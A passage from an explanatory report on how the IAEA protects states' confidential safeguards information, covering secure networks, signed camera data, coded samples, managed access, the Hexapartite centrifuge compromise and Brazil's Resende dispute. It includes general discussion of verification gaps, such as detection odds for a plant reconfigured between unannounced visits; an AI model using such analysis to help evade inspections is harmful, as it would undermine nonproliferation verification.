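Richter's disclosure is documented, but it is unclear whether the Agency took any action against him. By the time he testified, it could no longer dismiss him. It is also unclear whether the Agency has ever punished an inspector for disclosing safeguards information.

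### The chemical weapons alternative

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, faces much the same problem as the IAEA because its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants. Its member states put far more of the confidentiality rules into the treaty itself. The Convention's Confidentiality Annex, which Japan cited as a model in 1996, has a section on staff conduct and another on breaches.

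Some of its rules apply before any breach. Staff sign individual secrecy agreements that last for their employment and five years afterwards, while the annex's ban on disclosure has no time limit. The organisation must also notify a state at least 30 days before it clears any employee to see confidential information about that state. This requirement covers the office analysts whom the IAEA's designation procedure leaves out, although the annex does not expressly let the state veto them.

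The two systems differ most in what follows a complaint:

| Question | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Must a state's allegation lead to an investigation? | The published rules do not say | Yes, and promptly |
| What can happen to the employee? | Discipline, up to summary dismissal | "Punitive and disciplinary measures" |
| Who can waive immunity? | The Director General, consulting the Board where appropriate | The Director-General, for serious breaches |
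| Can the state claim against the organisation? | Possibly, under international law | No, the annex excludes liability for breaches by staff |
| Who hears a dispute between the two? | The Board, then a tribunal with binding powers | A commission appointed by the member states |

The OPCW used its procedure after someone leaked an internal engineering assessment of a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, in 2019. The Director-General ordered an investigation, and in February 2020 the OPCW published its conclusion that two former inspectors had failed to protect confidential information. Both had already left, so dismissal was no use as a penalty, as with Richter. But member states did learn what the investigators had found.

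A state has a better chance of finding out what happened to its secret under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because it can force an investigation and take any disagreement with the treaty's organisation, the OPCW, to a standing body. For compensation, its legal position is better under its IAEA safeguards agreement, at least on paper, because the OPCW's members ruled out that organisation's liability in advance. The investigation is probably more useful for most leaks, since a state that cannot find out who leaked its information will struggle to win an arbitration about it. Neither treaty gives a claim to the company whose secret was leaked.

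## How the information is classified, stored and opened to staff

The Agency can do little to someone who has leaked a secret, so states depend more on how few people can reach their information and how hard it is to copy. The Department of Safeguards sets and administers its own information security rules because, according to the IAEA's August 2025 report, the information it holds is critical.

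### How a declaration reaches Vienna

The government with the enrichment plant would probably submit its completed design questionnaire, including the capacity of 750,000 separative work units, through the State Declarations Portal. The Agency launched this web-based system in 2017. The portal also accepts accounting reports and declarations under the additional protocol, and the Agency sends its requests and acknowledgements through it. By the end of June 2025, 127 states had joined, along with the European Commission and the joint Brazilian-Argentine nuclear inspection agency.

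The IAEA says the portal has several layers of security but does not describe them. The portal keeps a log of exchanges, which would help an investigator establish when the Agency received the capacity figure. Some declared information still arrives on paper. The Agency recently introduced software to read these documents, so staff have less to type in by hand.

Plant operators may also send the IAEA operating data, often daily. A fuel fabrication plant, for example, might report what it has received, what it is processing and what it has shipped. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) calls this a "mailbox declaration", because the data goes into a secure electronic mailbox almost as soon as the operator records it. The operator has to commit to the figures before it knows whether inspectors are coming. In short-notice inspections, the inspectors then compare the figures with what is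 in the plant.

A competitor would learn more from daily figures than from an annual balance. But the operator has some influence over what it sends, because the Agency and the state decide the contents case by case, in coordination with the operator.

### Classification labels

The IAEA classifies the information it holds, but its main public accounts do not name the labels or explain what each requires. Its 2016 guidance for governments refers to a "comprehensive system of classification and access controls" and, for more detail, cites a November 2010 Board briefing that only member states can open.

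The IAEA writes in its 2025 report that it stores information at "the higher classification levels" in a computer environment with no connection to the internet. The plural suggests at least two higher levels, with at least one below them. It is unclear which level a design questionnaire gets, or whether its label ever expires. The "Restricted distribution" marking on Board papers does not answer this, because it concerns who receives a paper, not how the department stores the underlying files.

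Many governments publish the names of their classification levels, and the Agency could probably do the same without harm. For now, a company that runs an enrichment plant has to ask its government how the Agency will handle the company's secrets.

### The secure computer environment

The Department of Safeguards has a general-purpose network and a separate environment for more highly classified information. Both have the same security controls, but only the second is cut off from the internet. An attacker who tricks an employee into opening a malicious attachment might get into the general network. To reach the isolated environment, the attacker would also need a way to carry software in and data out, for instance on a USB stick.

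The isolation cannot be total, because a declaration that arrives over the web must be transferred to the isolated side if its classification requires it. The IAEA's 2025 account does not describe this transfer, which is presumably what an attacker would study first.

Older systems are another weak point. The Agency finished a large modernisation of its safeguards software on 15 May 2018, according to the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019). But during that year its staff were still preparing some old programs and databases for the move into the secure environment. Staff used these to evaluate measurements of nuclear material.

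To limit staff to the information their safeguards duties require, the department has a written policy on who should get access and an "authorization management" tool for controlling who may use the secure environment. An inspector who moves to another region should lose access to the enrichment plant's file, but the Agency has published little about how quickly it withdraws permissions.

Many people may still have a legitimate need for the information. At the end of 2018, the department had 757 regular staff and another 99 consultants, temporary staff, junior officers and experts whom the Agency did not pay. Most of them would have no reason to see any particular plant's file. But each state evaluation group has to consider everything the Agency knows about its state. Several levels of senior management and a committee then review the group's plan for safeguards in that state. Other committees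 review its evaluation reports, and each year special teams recheck the evaluations of selected states. These reviewers may never open the questionnaire itself, but they may well read conclusions based on it. Such reviews make mistakes less likely, but they also increase the number of people who could leak information.

The department has also introduced a chatbot. Its large language model runs offline on the Agency's premises, so employees' questions do not go to an outside AI company. The IAEA describes the chatbot's use as administrative support. If the department ever let it search safeguards files, the chatbot would need to apply each employee's access permissions, or employees could use it to read files they are not allowed to open.

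### Training and guarded doors

Staff who handle safeguards information, including those in other departments, can take classes and an online refresher course on how to classify and handle it. The department also runs phishing tests, sending employees imitations of the emails that attackers use to steal passwords or install malware. The IAEA's 2018 report does not give the share of employees who fell for them, so it is hard to tell how well the training works.

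The same report lists 74 internal "condition reports" opened during 2018, 11 of which the department closed by the end of the year. Internal audits produced 41 of the 74, and the total combines quality, safety and security problems, so the number of security incidents could be anywhere from a handful to a few dozen.

Physical security also matters, because an intruder inside the building may be able to reach information without using the internet. In 2018, the department introduced new procedures for physical security incidents and began to work more closely with the United Nations security service in Vienna. In 2023, it started to replace its entry control system, intrusion alarms and video monitoring. It expected to finish in early 2026.

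The department must also avoid losing the information. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (IAEA, 2020) lists better disaster recovery among the year's main developments. Since then, the department has been building recovery systems at Seibersdorf, the Agency's laboratory site outside Vienna, and has set up a backup site for its Tokyo office on United Nations University premises. Each backup lowers the risk of losing files to a fire or an attack, but it also gives the department another place to guard.

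### How data from cameras, seals and monitors travels

Many of the Agency's instruments send their data to Vienna or a regional office without waiting for an inspector to collect it. At the end of 2018, the IAEA was receiving 1,102 data streams from 137 facilities in 29 states, up from 932 streams a year earlier. A data stream is the flow of information from one instrument:

| Type of instrument | Streams, end of 2017 | Streams, end of 2018 |
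|---|---|---|
| Electronic seals | 510 | 560 |
| Surveillance cameras | 311 | 414 |
| Unattended monitors, such as radiation detectors | 111 | 128 |

The total is probably higher now. The IAEA's 2025 report does not give a new total, but it describes new routine transmissions from reactors in the United Arab Emirates and preparations for more at Chornobyl. Remote data has been particularly useful in Ukraine, where the war has made it hard for inspectors to reach some plants.

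The data originates inside a plant that the inspected state controls, and it may then cross a public network. The Agency therefore needs authentication to make sure that nobody alters the data on the way, and encryption to stop outsiders from reading it.

Suppose the enrichment plant's operator secretly removes a cylinder of uranium and wants to replace the camera's picture of the removal with an older one. The camera holds a secret digital key, which it uses to compute a signature from each picture and the time it was taken. Computers in Vienna hold a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them. The check fails if the operator alters a picture or its time, and an unaltered old picture still carries its original time, which shows that it is old.

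The Agency's current cameras sign and encrypt pictures before they leave the camera, so the operator never handles an unprotected copy. The Agency is also introducing an electronic seal called the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, in which "asymmetric" refers to a type of cryptographic key pair. By mid-2025 it had installed the seal at eight facilities in four states.

Authentication mainly protects the Agency against a cheating state, while encryption mainly protects the state and its companies against everyone else. Neither would reveal a photograph placed in front of the lens, so the Agency also puts seals on its own equipment. Its glossary lists evidence of tampering as a possible "anomaly", an observation that might point to a diversion of nuclear material.

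Encryption matters more as the instruments become more informative. Through its support programme, the United States has given the Agency a system for enrichment plants that measures the uranium's enrichment and the mass of uranium-235 in each cylinder of feed, product or waste, without an inspector present. Anyone who could read all of its measurements might be able to work out the plant's output in separative work units almost week by week.

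Under Article 14 of the additional protocol, a state must permit and protect these transmissions, and the Agency may use satellite links that the state does not use. The transmissions must be made with regard for the need to protect commercial secrets and sensitive design information. Even so, in 2018 some states did not let the Agency send safeguards data to its headquarters, and the Agency complained that this made safeguards less efficient and more expensive.

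Refusing to let data be sent electronically probably doesn't make a state's secrets much safer. An inspector may have to collect the same data at the plant and carry it to Vienna, which replaces the risk of interception with the risk that a device is lost or stolen. In 2018, inspectors and technicians carried about 4,500 pieces of equipment to the field by hand. The head of the Department of Safeguards set up a working group on protecting information in the field, and the introductory course for new inspectors gained a module on the subject.

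### How samples lose their names

Many more outsiders handle environmental samples. In 2018, the Agency collected 420 samples, and laboratories analysed 928 subsamples. The Agency's own laboratory at Seibersdorf analysed 123 of these, or about 13 per cent, and partner laboratories analysed the rest. By 2025, the Agency's network included 26 qualified laboratories, some of them in the United States, Russia and China.

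By contrast, the Agency's own nuclear material laboratory analysed all the samples that inspectors took in 2018 to check states' uranium and plutonium accounts. At enrichment plants, inspectors can use a system called COMPUCEA to analyse uranium hexafluoride without shipping samples.

Before a dust sample goes to a partner laboratory, staff at Seibersdorf check it for radioactivity and replace the details of its origin with a code. The laboratory receives part of the sample under that code and reports its results under the same code. Agency staff then match the results to the building where the inspector took the sample. The laboratory's analysts should never learn which state or plant the sample came from.

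Many of the laboratories belong to governments, so the code helps the Agency keep its promise not to pass one state's information to another. It also makes the results more credible, because an analyst in Russia or the United States cannot easily skew a result to help a friendly state or hurt a rival without knowing which state the sample came from. The Agency can also test a laboratory without warning it by including material of known composition among the samples.

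But an analyst may still be able to infer a coded sample's origin from the dust itself. If it contains uranium particles enriched to 60 per cent, only a few countries are likely sources, and the timing of an inspection reported in the news might narrow the list further. A laboratory with close ties to an intelligence service may also have other samples to compare. Coding therefore protects an ordinary fuel plant, whose dust resembles that of many others, better than a plant that does something unusual, whose results other governments would most like to see.

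### Intrusions in 2012 and 2013

In November 2012, a group calling itself Parastoo published contact details for more than 100 experts who worked with the Agency and urged them to sign a petition for an investigation of Israel's nuclear centre at Dimona. The Agency confirmed that someone had stolen the details from an old server, which it had shut down some time earlier. Yukiya Amano, then the Director General, said the thieves had not taken sensitive safeguards information.

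That assurance came from the organisation that had lost the data, but it is plausible, since many of the Agency's servers have nothing to do with inspections. The theft still exposed people an attacker might want to target. An attacker with a genuine list of experts can write a convincing email that appears to come from a colleague, and outside experts may not have had the training the Agency gives its staff. The Agency also had to explain how data had leaked from a server it no longer used.

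In October 2013, the Agency disclosed that malicious software had infected some computers in shared areas of its Vienna headquarters. The software may have exposed data on USB sticks that visitors used in these machines, and a visiting diplomat's stick might well have held confidential papers. The Agency said the infection had not affected data on its own network, which would mean the attackers got no safeguards data from the Agency.

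Neither attack is known to have reached the isolated environment, so they are little evidence of how well it works. Isolation also cannot stop an authorised reader from photographing a screen, or protect a paper after the Agency has sent it to governments. The restricted implementation reports for 2018 and 2019 both leaked, and confidential Agency documents had reportedly reached Iranian officials more than a decade earlier.

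## How a state limits what inspectors see and take away

Hackers and disloyal employees can expose only what the Agency has, so a state's surest way to protect a secret is to keep it from the Agency. Safeguards agreements let a state withhold information the Agency does not need, keep its most sensitive papers at the plant, and control which parts of a building inspectors see. Each of these protections also limits what the Agency can find out, and a state hiding a weapons programme would ask for the same ones as a state protecting a valuable centrifuge design.

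### Papers that stay at the plant

Paragraph 8 of INFCIRC/153, as reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, allows the Agency to require only "the minimum amount of information" it needs for its work. In the design questionnaire, the state therefore has to give the example plant's capacity, 750,000 separative work units a year, but does not have to explain how each centrifuge achieves its share.

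*Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009), which the US Department of Energy paid for, sets the same limit. According to the guide, the Agency does not need to verify the internal design of rotors, bearings or housings, but it does need enough information to confirm that the operator is building and running the plant as declared.

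Safeguards require some design information that a state may consider too sensitive to send to the Agency. Under paragraph 8, the Agency must be prepared to examine this information on the state's premises if the state asks. The state then need not send a copy, as long as inspectors can readily look at the information again. The paragraph covers whatever "the State regards as being of particular sensitivity", so the state does not have to prove that a leak would do harm.

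The papers usually sit in a secure enclosure at the plant, with one seal from the Agency and one from the national authorities, so neither side can open it without the other finding out. Durst and colleagues mention albums of reference photographs, which inspectors take out during a visit and compare with the plant's pipes. The Agency also has a laser scanner that records a room in three dimensions. It captures fine details of the design, so the plant's owner has even more reason to want control of the scan files.

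When inspectors can examine a drawing only on the state's premises, an analyst in Vienna cannot consult it and has to rely on what the inspectors remember or were allowed to note down. The state also keeps evidence that might incriminate it. A seal would show that the state had opened the cabinet where the drawing is kept, but it could not stop the state from doing so or from refusing to let the inspectors back in.

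A state can also ask for a special material balance area around a commercially sensitive step in the process. Inspectors then measure the uranium that enters and leaves that step without seeing inside it. This works well if the only worry is that someone will steal declared uranium, but less well if the operator might use the step to process undeclared uranium.

### Routes, curtains and managed access

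Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, inspectors on a routine visit may go only to "strategic points" that the Agency and the state have specified in advance. They may also examine the plant's accounting and operating records. The Agency negotiates a facility attachment for each plant, and this document can specify which instruments the inspectors bring, how often they use them and where cameras may go. The state may have its own people accompany the inspectors.

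The state also normally knows when inspectors are coming. It gets at least 24 hours' notice for a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week for most others. The plant in the example, whose product is enriched to 4.5 per cent, would get a week. A state could hide a good deal in that time, so the Agency is allowed to make some routine inspections without notice.

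The additional protocol gives inspectors much broader access. They can ask to see any place on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. States accepted this partly because Article 7 entitles them to managed access, which means arrangements that let inspectors answer their question while sensitive items stay hidden. Under the same article, these arrangements may not prevent the Agency from doing what it must to provide "credible assurance" that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

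Suppose the inspectors ask to enter the workshop that an unrelated company rents inside the enrichment plant's boundary. The company makes machine parts and does not want strangers to see its moulds. It could cover the moulds and switch off its computer screens, then let the inspectors walk around, check for radiation and take dust samples from the benches. If the dust contained enriched uranium, the inspectors could no longer accept the covers unless the company had some other way to explain the uranium.

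The IAEA's guidance for designers of enrichment plants says that an operator should consider curtains and covers only if it cannot protect a secret by keeping inspectors away from it. The guidance suggests fixed inspection routes from which inspectors can see the necessary pipes but not proprietary equipment. It does not explain this preference, but inspectors would presumably ask more questions about a covered object in the middle of a room than about one their route never passes.

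Durst and colleagues say that operators and governments must announce in advance where they want managed access. Under Article 7, the state "may" do so when it submits its declarations, but does not have to. Announcing in advance is still sensible, because two hours is not long to prepare a large plant. If the state conceals too much, inspectors may be unable to reach a conclusion, and the matter can go to the Board. More often, the Agency clarifies the limits with the state and then returns.

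A state can also restrict what instruments send out of the plant. Either side may insist that a supplementary arrangement specify the details of remote transmission under Article 14 of the protocol. The state could use this to argue for, say, a seal that reports only whether someone has opened it instead of a camera that sends pictures. Encryption protects pictures on their way to Vienna but does not keep them from the Agency.

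### The Hexapartite Safeguards Project

These rules were hardest to apply in the halls where centrifuges run. After comprehensive safeguards came into force in the countries of Euratom, the European Community's nuclear organisation, the Agency had to decide how to inspect the enrichment plant at Almelo in the Netherlands. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews by the US government laboratory PNNL, a former Agency official recalls that the plant refused to let inspectors into the halls. Inspectors could work outside them, but the official says this could not rule out that the operator was diverting uranium or enriching it beyond the declared level.

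The official was right that working outside limits what inspectors can detect. They can weigh the cylinders that the operator shows them and check that the uranium going in matches the uranium coming out. But the declared figures will still balance if the operator secretly feeds in extra uranium and removes the product.

In November 1980, six countries with centrifuge technology (Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Australia) joined the IAEA and Euratom inspectorates in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984) reports that they settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access" after two and a half years. Inspectors would do most of their work outside the centrifuge halls, but could enter them a limited number of times at moments the operator could not predict.

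The compromise relies on how centrifuge plants enrich uranium. A single centrifuge does very little enrichment, so operators connect many of them into a group called a cascade. A plant that makes reactor fuel runs its cascades side by side. To make weapon material, the operator could connect them in series, feeding the product of one into the next. An inspector could see this change in the pipes between the cascades without learning anything about the inside of a rotor.

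By 2009, inspectors were making between 4 and 14 of these visits a year to each plant, usually within two hours of notifying the national authorities. Durst and colleagues list what they may do in the hall:

- look for undeclared equipment that could feed uranium into the cascades or withdraw it;
- check whether anyone has connected the cascades in series;
- measure radiation from the main pipes to detect highly enriched uranium, meaning uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more;
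- wipe surfaces for dust samples;
- take samples of the gas, although plants seldom allow this.

Centrifuge casings hide the rotors and bearings from inspectors. National authorities and operators generally do not let the Agency put cameras in the centrifuge halls, so there are usually no recordings to steal.

The project also limited what inspectors learn from the radiation measurement. It chose a "go/no-go" technique, which shows only whether the gas in a pipe is below 20 per cent enrichment, according to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*. An exact reading would be more useful to inspectors, but also to a competitor trying to work out how well the cascade performs.

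The threshold leaves a gap, because the instrument would still give a "go" if a plant that had declared a maximum of 5 per cent were making 19 per cent material. By the usual formula, reaching 19 per cent takes about nine-tenths of the separative work needed for weapon material. In 1996 inspectors partly closed this gap when they began taking dust samples inside cascade halls, which can show enrichment above the declared level. The samples also reveal more about the plant than the go/no-go reading does.

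The chance of detection also depends on the number of visits. Suppose an operator needs a month to rearrange the pipes, make some weapon material and put everything back. If visits are random, the chance that at least one falls within that month is about 30 per cent with four visits a year and about 70 per cent with 14. Other checks improve those odds, but the operator of a large plant might need less than a month. Once the pipes were in place, the plant in the example could turn natural uranium into 25 kilograms of uranium-235 at 90 per cent enrichment, the Agency's "significant quantity", in about three days.

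In its guidance, the IAEA acknowledges that the project's approach has weaknesses and that a plant could make highly enriched uranium faster than the Agency used to assume. It also describes newer measures, such as checks for undeclared cylinders and instruments that monitor the flow and enrichment of the gas inside the plant. Most of these measures require the operator to reveal more than the countries agreed to in 1983.

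Even the limited access of 1983 was hard to agree on. Using documents released by the American, British and German governments, Walker (2017) found in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* that disputes, particularly about entry to sensitive areas, had held up a common approach for more than a decade before the project began. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, which ran their enrichment business together, sometimes failed to reach a common position. By late 1981, the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would conclude a separate facility attachment for Almelo against their wishes.

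Walker finds a better case for the three-country partnership at Almelo than for the argument that it got in the way of an efficient agreement. In his view, the partnership was itself a barrier to proliferation and, together with the limited-access approach, did more good than a separate Dutch deal would have done. The partnership was plausibly a barrier, because it is harder for one government to misuse a plant that it shares with two others. That is also a reason to be careful about copying the limited-access approach in a country that owns its plant alone.

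### Resende

In 2004, Brazil was preparing to start an enrichment plant at Resende with centrifuges that its navy had developed. Brazil regarded the centrifuges as new, proprietary technology that needed protection from industrial competitors, according to Arms Control Today's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). The Agency wanted a better view of the centrifuges to be sure nobody was diverting uranium to a weapons programme.

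The dispute broke out in April, when inspectors visited the plant and Brazil did not let them see many of the centrifuge components. Walls and coverings hid some of the equipment. Brazil admitted covering part of it and said it needed to protect proprietary technology, according to NTI's *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions*. Inspectors had to stay near the plant and monitor the uranium entering and leaving, Arms Control Today reported that autumn. Brazil was in effect offering what Almelo had offered before the Hexapartite project, with the same flaw. NTI notes that Article III of the NPT makes inspections mandatory for Brazil but also requires safeguards to avoid hampering a country's economic and technological development.

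Brazil's science minister, Eduardo Campos, said on 6 October that the government wanted to help the inspectors but would protect its technology "as all countries in the world do" (EBC's *Brazil is open to inspection of nuclear facilities* (2004)). The Hexapartite countries had indeed kept their own rotors and bearings secret. But the Carnegie Endowment (2004), a Washington think tank, noted that the Agency was already inspecting ten other centrifuge plants, and Brazil was asking to hide more than their owners did.

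On 19 October, Brazil let inspectors see the centrifuges' pipes and valves but kept the rest of the machines behind panels. This concession allowed the inspectors to look for changes to the cascades and for places where an operator might add or remove uranium. They could still check the uranium entering and leaving the plant.

A second team came from 16 to 18 November to verify the plant's design, and Campos soon announced that Resende would start processing uranium before the end of the year. The Agency's spokeswoman was more cautious at first, saying that it was still assessing how to inspect the plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact*. A Brazilian foreign ministry official said that reports of preliminary approval sounded correct, but that as far as he knew Brazil had not had a formal reply, according to a US embassy cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*.

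The IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, then confirmed that Brazil and the agency had reached an agreement. *IAEA and Brazil agree on atomic inspection* (MercoPress, 2004) reports that the plant would enrich only small amounts of uranium for the first six to eight months while the authorities made final adjustments. Brazil had insisted throughout that it would not let inspectors see the centrifuges in full, and the agreement seems to have left at least part of them hidden.

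The United States had pressed Brazil for full access. It feared that Brazil's example would encourage countries such as Iran to refuse inspections, according to India Environment Portal's *More nuclear freedom for Brazil*. Milhollin and Palmer (2004) also warned in *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* that the outcome would set a precedent for Iran.

In the version of their article on the website of the Wisconsin Project, a research group, Milhollin and Palmer also call it unlikely that Brazil feared the Agency would leak industrial secrets. They suggest that Brazil was hiding where the centrifuges came from. Brazil had arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab in 1996. He had worked for a German firm that developed centrifuges for Urenco, the British, German and Dutch enrichment company, and Germany wanted to prosecute him for selling centrifuge blueprints to Iraq. Milhollin and Palmer cite evidence that he and other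 experts had helped Brazil too. Campos maintained that the technology was entirely Brazilian, but Arms Control Today's *Brazil as Litmus Test* mentions persistent rumours of a German or Pakistani design.

If Milhollin and Palmer were right, the panels protected Brazil from embarrassment, and perhaps from a claim by Urenco, more than from competitors. This would not show that Brazil wanted a bomb, since a plant with a stolen design can make ordinary reactor fuel, and a comprehensive agreement is mainly meant to find out what happens to the uranium. But it does show a problem with letting the state decide what is commercially sensitive, because inspectors cannot check the claim without seeing what they are not supposed to see.

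Article 7's condition did not apply to the dispute because Brazil had no additional protocol. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies still did not list Brazil as a signatory at the end of 2025. The two sides had to negotiate under the older, vaguer terms of Brazil's safeguards agreement, which require the Agency to verify the uranium without hampering the country's development.

### How the United States protects its companies

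A company that owns a secret depends on its government to negotiate with the Agency. The United States has published rules for how companies and the government deal with each other. Under 10 CFR 75.13, a federal regulation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally sends the Agency the safeguards information that companies submit, but a company can ask the NRC not to send particularly sensitive information that the company customarily keeps confidential.

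To keep information from being sent to the Agency, a company has to ask when it submits the information, identify the document or passage, and give its full reasons. The NRC then weighs the company's competitive position against the country's promise to cooperate with the Agency, according to the NRC's *Communication of information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*. It also considers the Agency's duty to protect commercial secrets, which presumably makes it harder for a company to argue that sending a document is dangerous. If the NRC grants the request, it chooses a place where the document will remain readily available to inspectors.

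Under INFCIRC/153, a state can have information examined on its own premises if it regards the information as particularly sensitive. An American company that wants the same treatment must first convince its regulator, the NRC. Even if the NRC has already agreed to withhold a document from the public, the company must make a separate request to keep it from being sent to the IAEA in Vienna.

Where the safeguards agreements permit, the NRC can also restrict access more than the company asked, by deciding that the IAEA will neither receive certain design information nor examine it in the United States. That power would be more worrying in a country without nuclear weapons, where safeguards are meant to cover all nuclear material.

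Another section, 10 CFR 95.36, covers classified information. A company may show an inspector classified information only if it is relevant to the inspection and the NRC has confirmed in writing that the inspector represents the Agency and may make the visit. This authorisation does not extend to "Restricted Data", a legal category that covers secrets about designing nuclear weapons and producing material for them.

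Companies may give inspectors copies of classified documents if the NRC's authorisation allows it and they mark the copies for release to the Agency. For five years after the visit, they must keep a record of every document they released, the date, and the kinds of documents the inspector saw, according to the text on FindLaw, a legal website. If a document later leaked to a rival company and the record showed that no inspector had seen or received it, the government could stop suspecting the Agency.

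### What concealment costs

Hiding a centrifuge's performance from inspectors weakens verification more than hiding the design of its bearings, which does not show where the uranium went. Suppose the operator of the example plant declares that each of its 15,000 centrifuges delivers 40 units a year, but they actually deliver 50. The plant then has 150,000 units of capacity that the Agency does not know about, enough to make weapon material for more than 20 bombs a year if the operator can also obtain undeclared uranium.

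Inspectors might detect this in other ways, such as by measuring the flow of gas through the pipes, but operators may consider those measurements commercially sensitive too. A state that wants to hide its machines should therefore expect to reveal more about what passes through them. If an agreement restricted both, the Agency would have to rely heavily on what the operator tells it.

Minimising data also makes it harder to correct a mistake later. If a new suspicion arises about a plant, analysts can re-examine an old camera recording or a stored dust sample for something they missed, but they can do very little with a go/no-go reading from five years ago.

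Defenders of these concessions usually argue that states would otherwise refuse access altogether, and Almelo is good evidence for this. The plant's owners were not suspected of wanting a bomb, yet they turned inspectors away, and it took years of negotiation to agree on even a few unannounced visits. Inspectors were much better off seeing the pipes for an hour than waiting outside. The six countries might eventually have accepted more, but the disputes Walker describes make it doubtful that they would have done so soon.

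Resende supports the reply less well. Brazil already had a legal duty to let the Agency verify its uranium, and it wanted to start its plant, so the Agency had some leverage. Brazil conceded part of its position within about six months. The agreement got inspectors into the plant, but it also gave other governments reason to think that a state could get permission to conceal more than its peers by first refusing access.

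The Agency can guard against this by involving the Board. Under paragraph 76 of INFCIRC/153, if a state decides that unusual circumstances call for extra limits on access, it must promptly make arrangements with the Agency that still let inspectors do their job. The Director General must report each arrangement to the Board. The other governments then know that a state has asked to hide more than usual and can ask why, without learning the secret itself.

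## Reports to member governments and how they reach the press

The Director General's reports to the Board are the main lawful way for specific safeguards information to leave the Secretariat. Most cover a single country, but one each year covers safeguards worldwide. Agency staff also explain their findings to diplomats in technical briefings. The written reports go to far more governments than the 35 on the Board, and journalists often obtain them within days.

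### What the reports contain

The Director General writes country reports mainly about states with unresolved questions. In March 2026, the Board's agenda had separate items on safeguards in North Korea, Syria and Iran, according to an IAEA press notice (2026).

These reports can be very detailed. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), dated 12 November 2025, the Director General estimated that Iran had 9,040.5 kilograms of uranium in the form of uranium hexafluoride when Israel attacked that June. He broke this down by enrichment level: 2,391.1 kilograms up to 2 per cent, 6,024.4 up to 5 per cent, 184.1 up to 20 per cent and 440.9 up to 60 per cent. He also named the plants affected by the attacks, listed the inspections Iran had allowed and refused, and summarised recent letters between Iran and the Agency. He disclosed that Iran had told the Agency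 on 12 June about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors still did not know exactly where it was, because the attacks began before they could visit.

The annual Safeguards Implementation Report covers every state with an agreement in force. The Secretariat asks the Board to publish only the opening parts. The IAEA's reports for 2018 and 2019 divide up roughly like this:

| Part of the report | What it contains | Does the Secretariat ask the Board to release it? |
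|---|---|---|
| Safeguards Statement | Conclusions for groups of states, such as whether all their nuclear material stayed in peaceful use | Yes |
| Background and Summary | How the Agency reached those conclusions, with worldwide totals and the status of agreements | Yes |
| Implementation and difficulties | Work with each group of states, and problems with information and access | No |
| Spending | Voluntary contributions by donor, and the estimated cost of safeguards in each state | No |
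| Appendices | Data on safeguards activities, first in total and then by state | No |

The cost of safeguards in each state can reveal where the Agency is concentrating its effort. The Secretariat starts from average costs and adjusts them for the days inspectors spent in the field, the samples they took, and the equipment and satellite images used. It adjusts them further for states that needed extra work at headquarters. A government that sees a sudden rise could therefore infer that analysts in Vienna have become more interested in it or in its neighbour.

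If the state with the example enrichment plant has no other large plant, its entry in effect describes that plant alone. A rival company could not work out the plant's capacity from the entry, but could see roughly how much inspection the plant gets. The spending figures can also embarrass the Agency. In 2018, the United States supplied 68 per cent of the nearly €30 million in voluntary funding for safeguards, which anyone could use to argue that the Agency depends on Washington.

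Little is known publicly about the technical briefings, and much of what is known comes from Iran. In a letter published as the IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), Iran complained that staff presented "very detailed but unnecessary information" at the briefings. Oral updates to diplomats can also become public. Goldschmidt's *Statement of the DDG-SG In the June 2005 Board of Governors' Meeting* (2005) is the text of an oral update on Iran by the Agency's head of safeguards. It is marked "highly confidential" but is now on a public website.

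### What restricted distribution means

The IAEA does not release papers marked "Restricted distribution" to the public. It does send them to every member state, the United Nations, some UN agencies, and bodies such as the European Union and the League of Arab States, as Australia explained to the Board in *IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2016).

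Governments read Board papers on GovAtom, an Agency website. According to Jensby, Chong Mejia de Requat and Glass, in *GovAtom*, Board members, staff at every member's mission to the Agency and officials in national nuclear authorities can register. The user's mission has to sign and stamp the registration form, and should send another form when the user leaves. Iran said in 2021 that the site had more than 1,000 users, and that some had left their missions but kept active accounts. The Agency does not seem to have published its own figure, but a system that relies on about 180 governments to report departures probably misses some.

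The label also puts few clear obligations on these readers. In a 1996 proposal to the Board, the Secretariat acknowledged that its markings "have never been defined" and that each government handled the papers under its own rules. McIntosh and Burr got the proposal from a source outside the Agency and published extracts in *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say*.

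The Board adopted a policy on releasing its papers that March. By Australia's account, papers become public two years after they are issued, except for the Safeguards Implementation Report and documents about closed sessions. The Board can shorten or lengthen the period in a particular case. When it confirmed the policy in 2009, members expected early release to be exceptional, according to the chair's summary.

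Ordinary papers have taken much longer than two years. McIntosh and Burr reported in April 2015 that the Board had released very few, and that even records more than 30 years old were still closed. In March 2016, Australia told the Board that the Agency had reviewed most Board records up to 2000 and derestricted nearly all of them. Either the Agency had worked quickly in the meantime or the released papers were hard to find. Even by Australia's account, the Agency was more than a decade behind.

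Reports on Iran are the exception. Early release has become fairly normal for them, because a member state can ask the Board to derestrict a report at the meeting that discusses it. The Agency released its report of 19 February 2015 on 4 March, after such a request. The Board derestricted the report of 12 November 2025, including all its figures on Iran's uranium, eight days later.

### How quickly the reports get out

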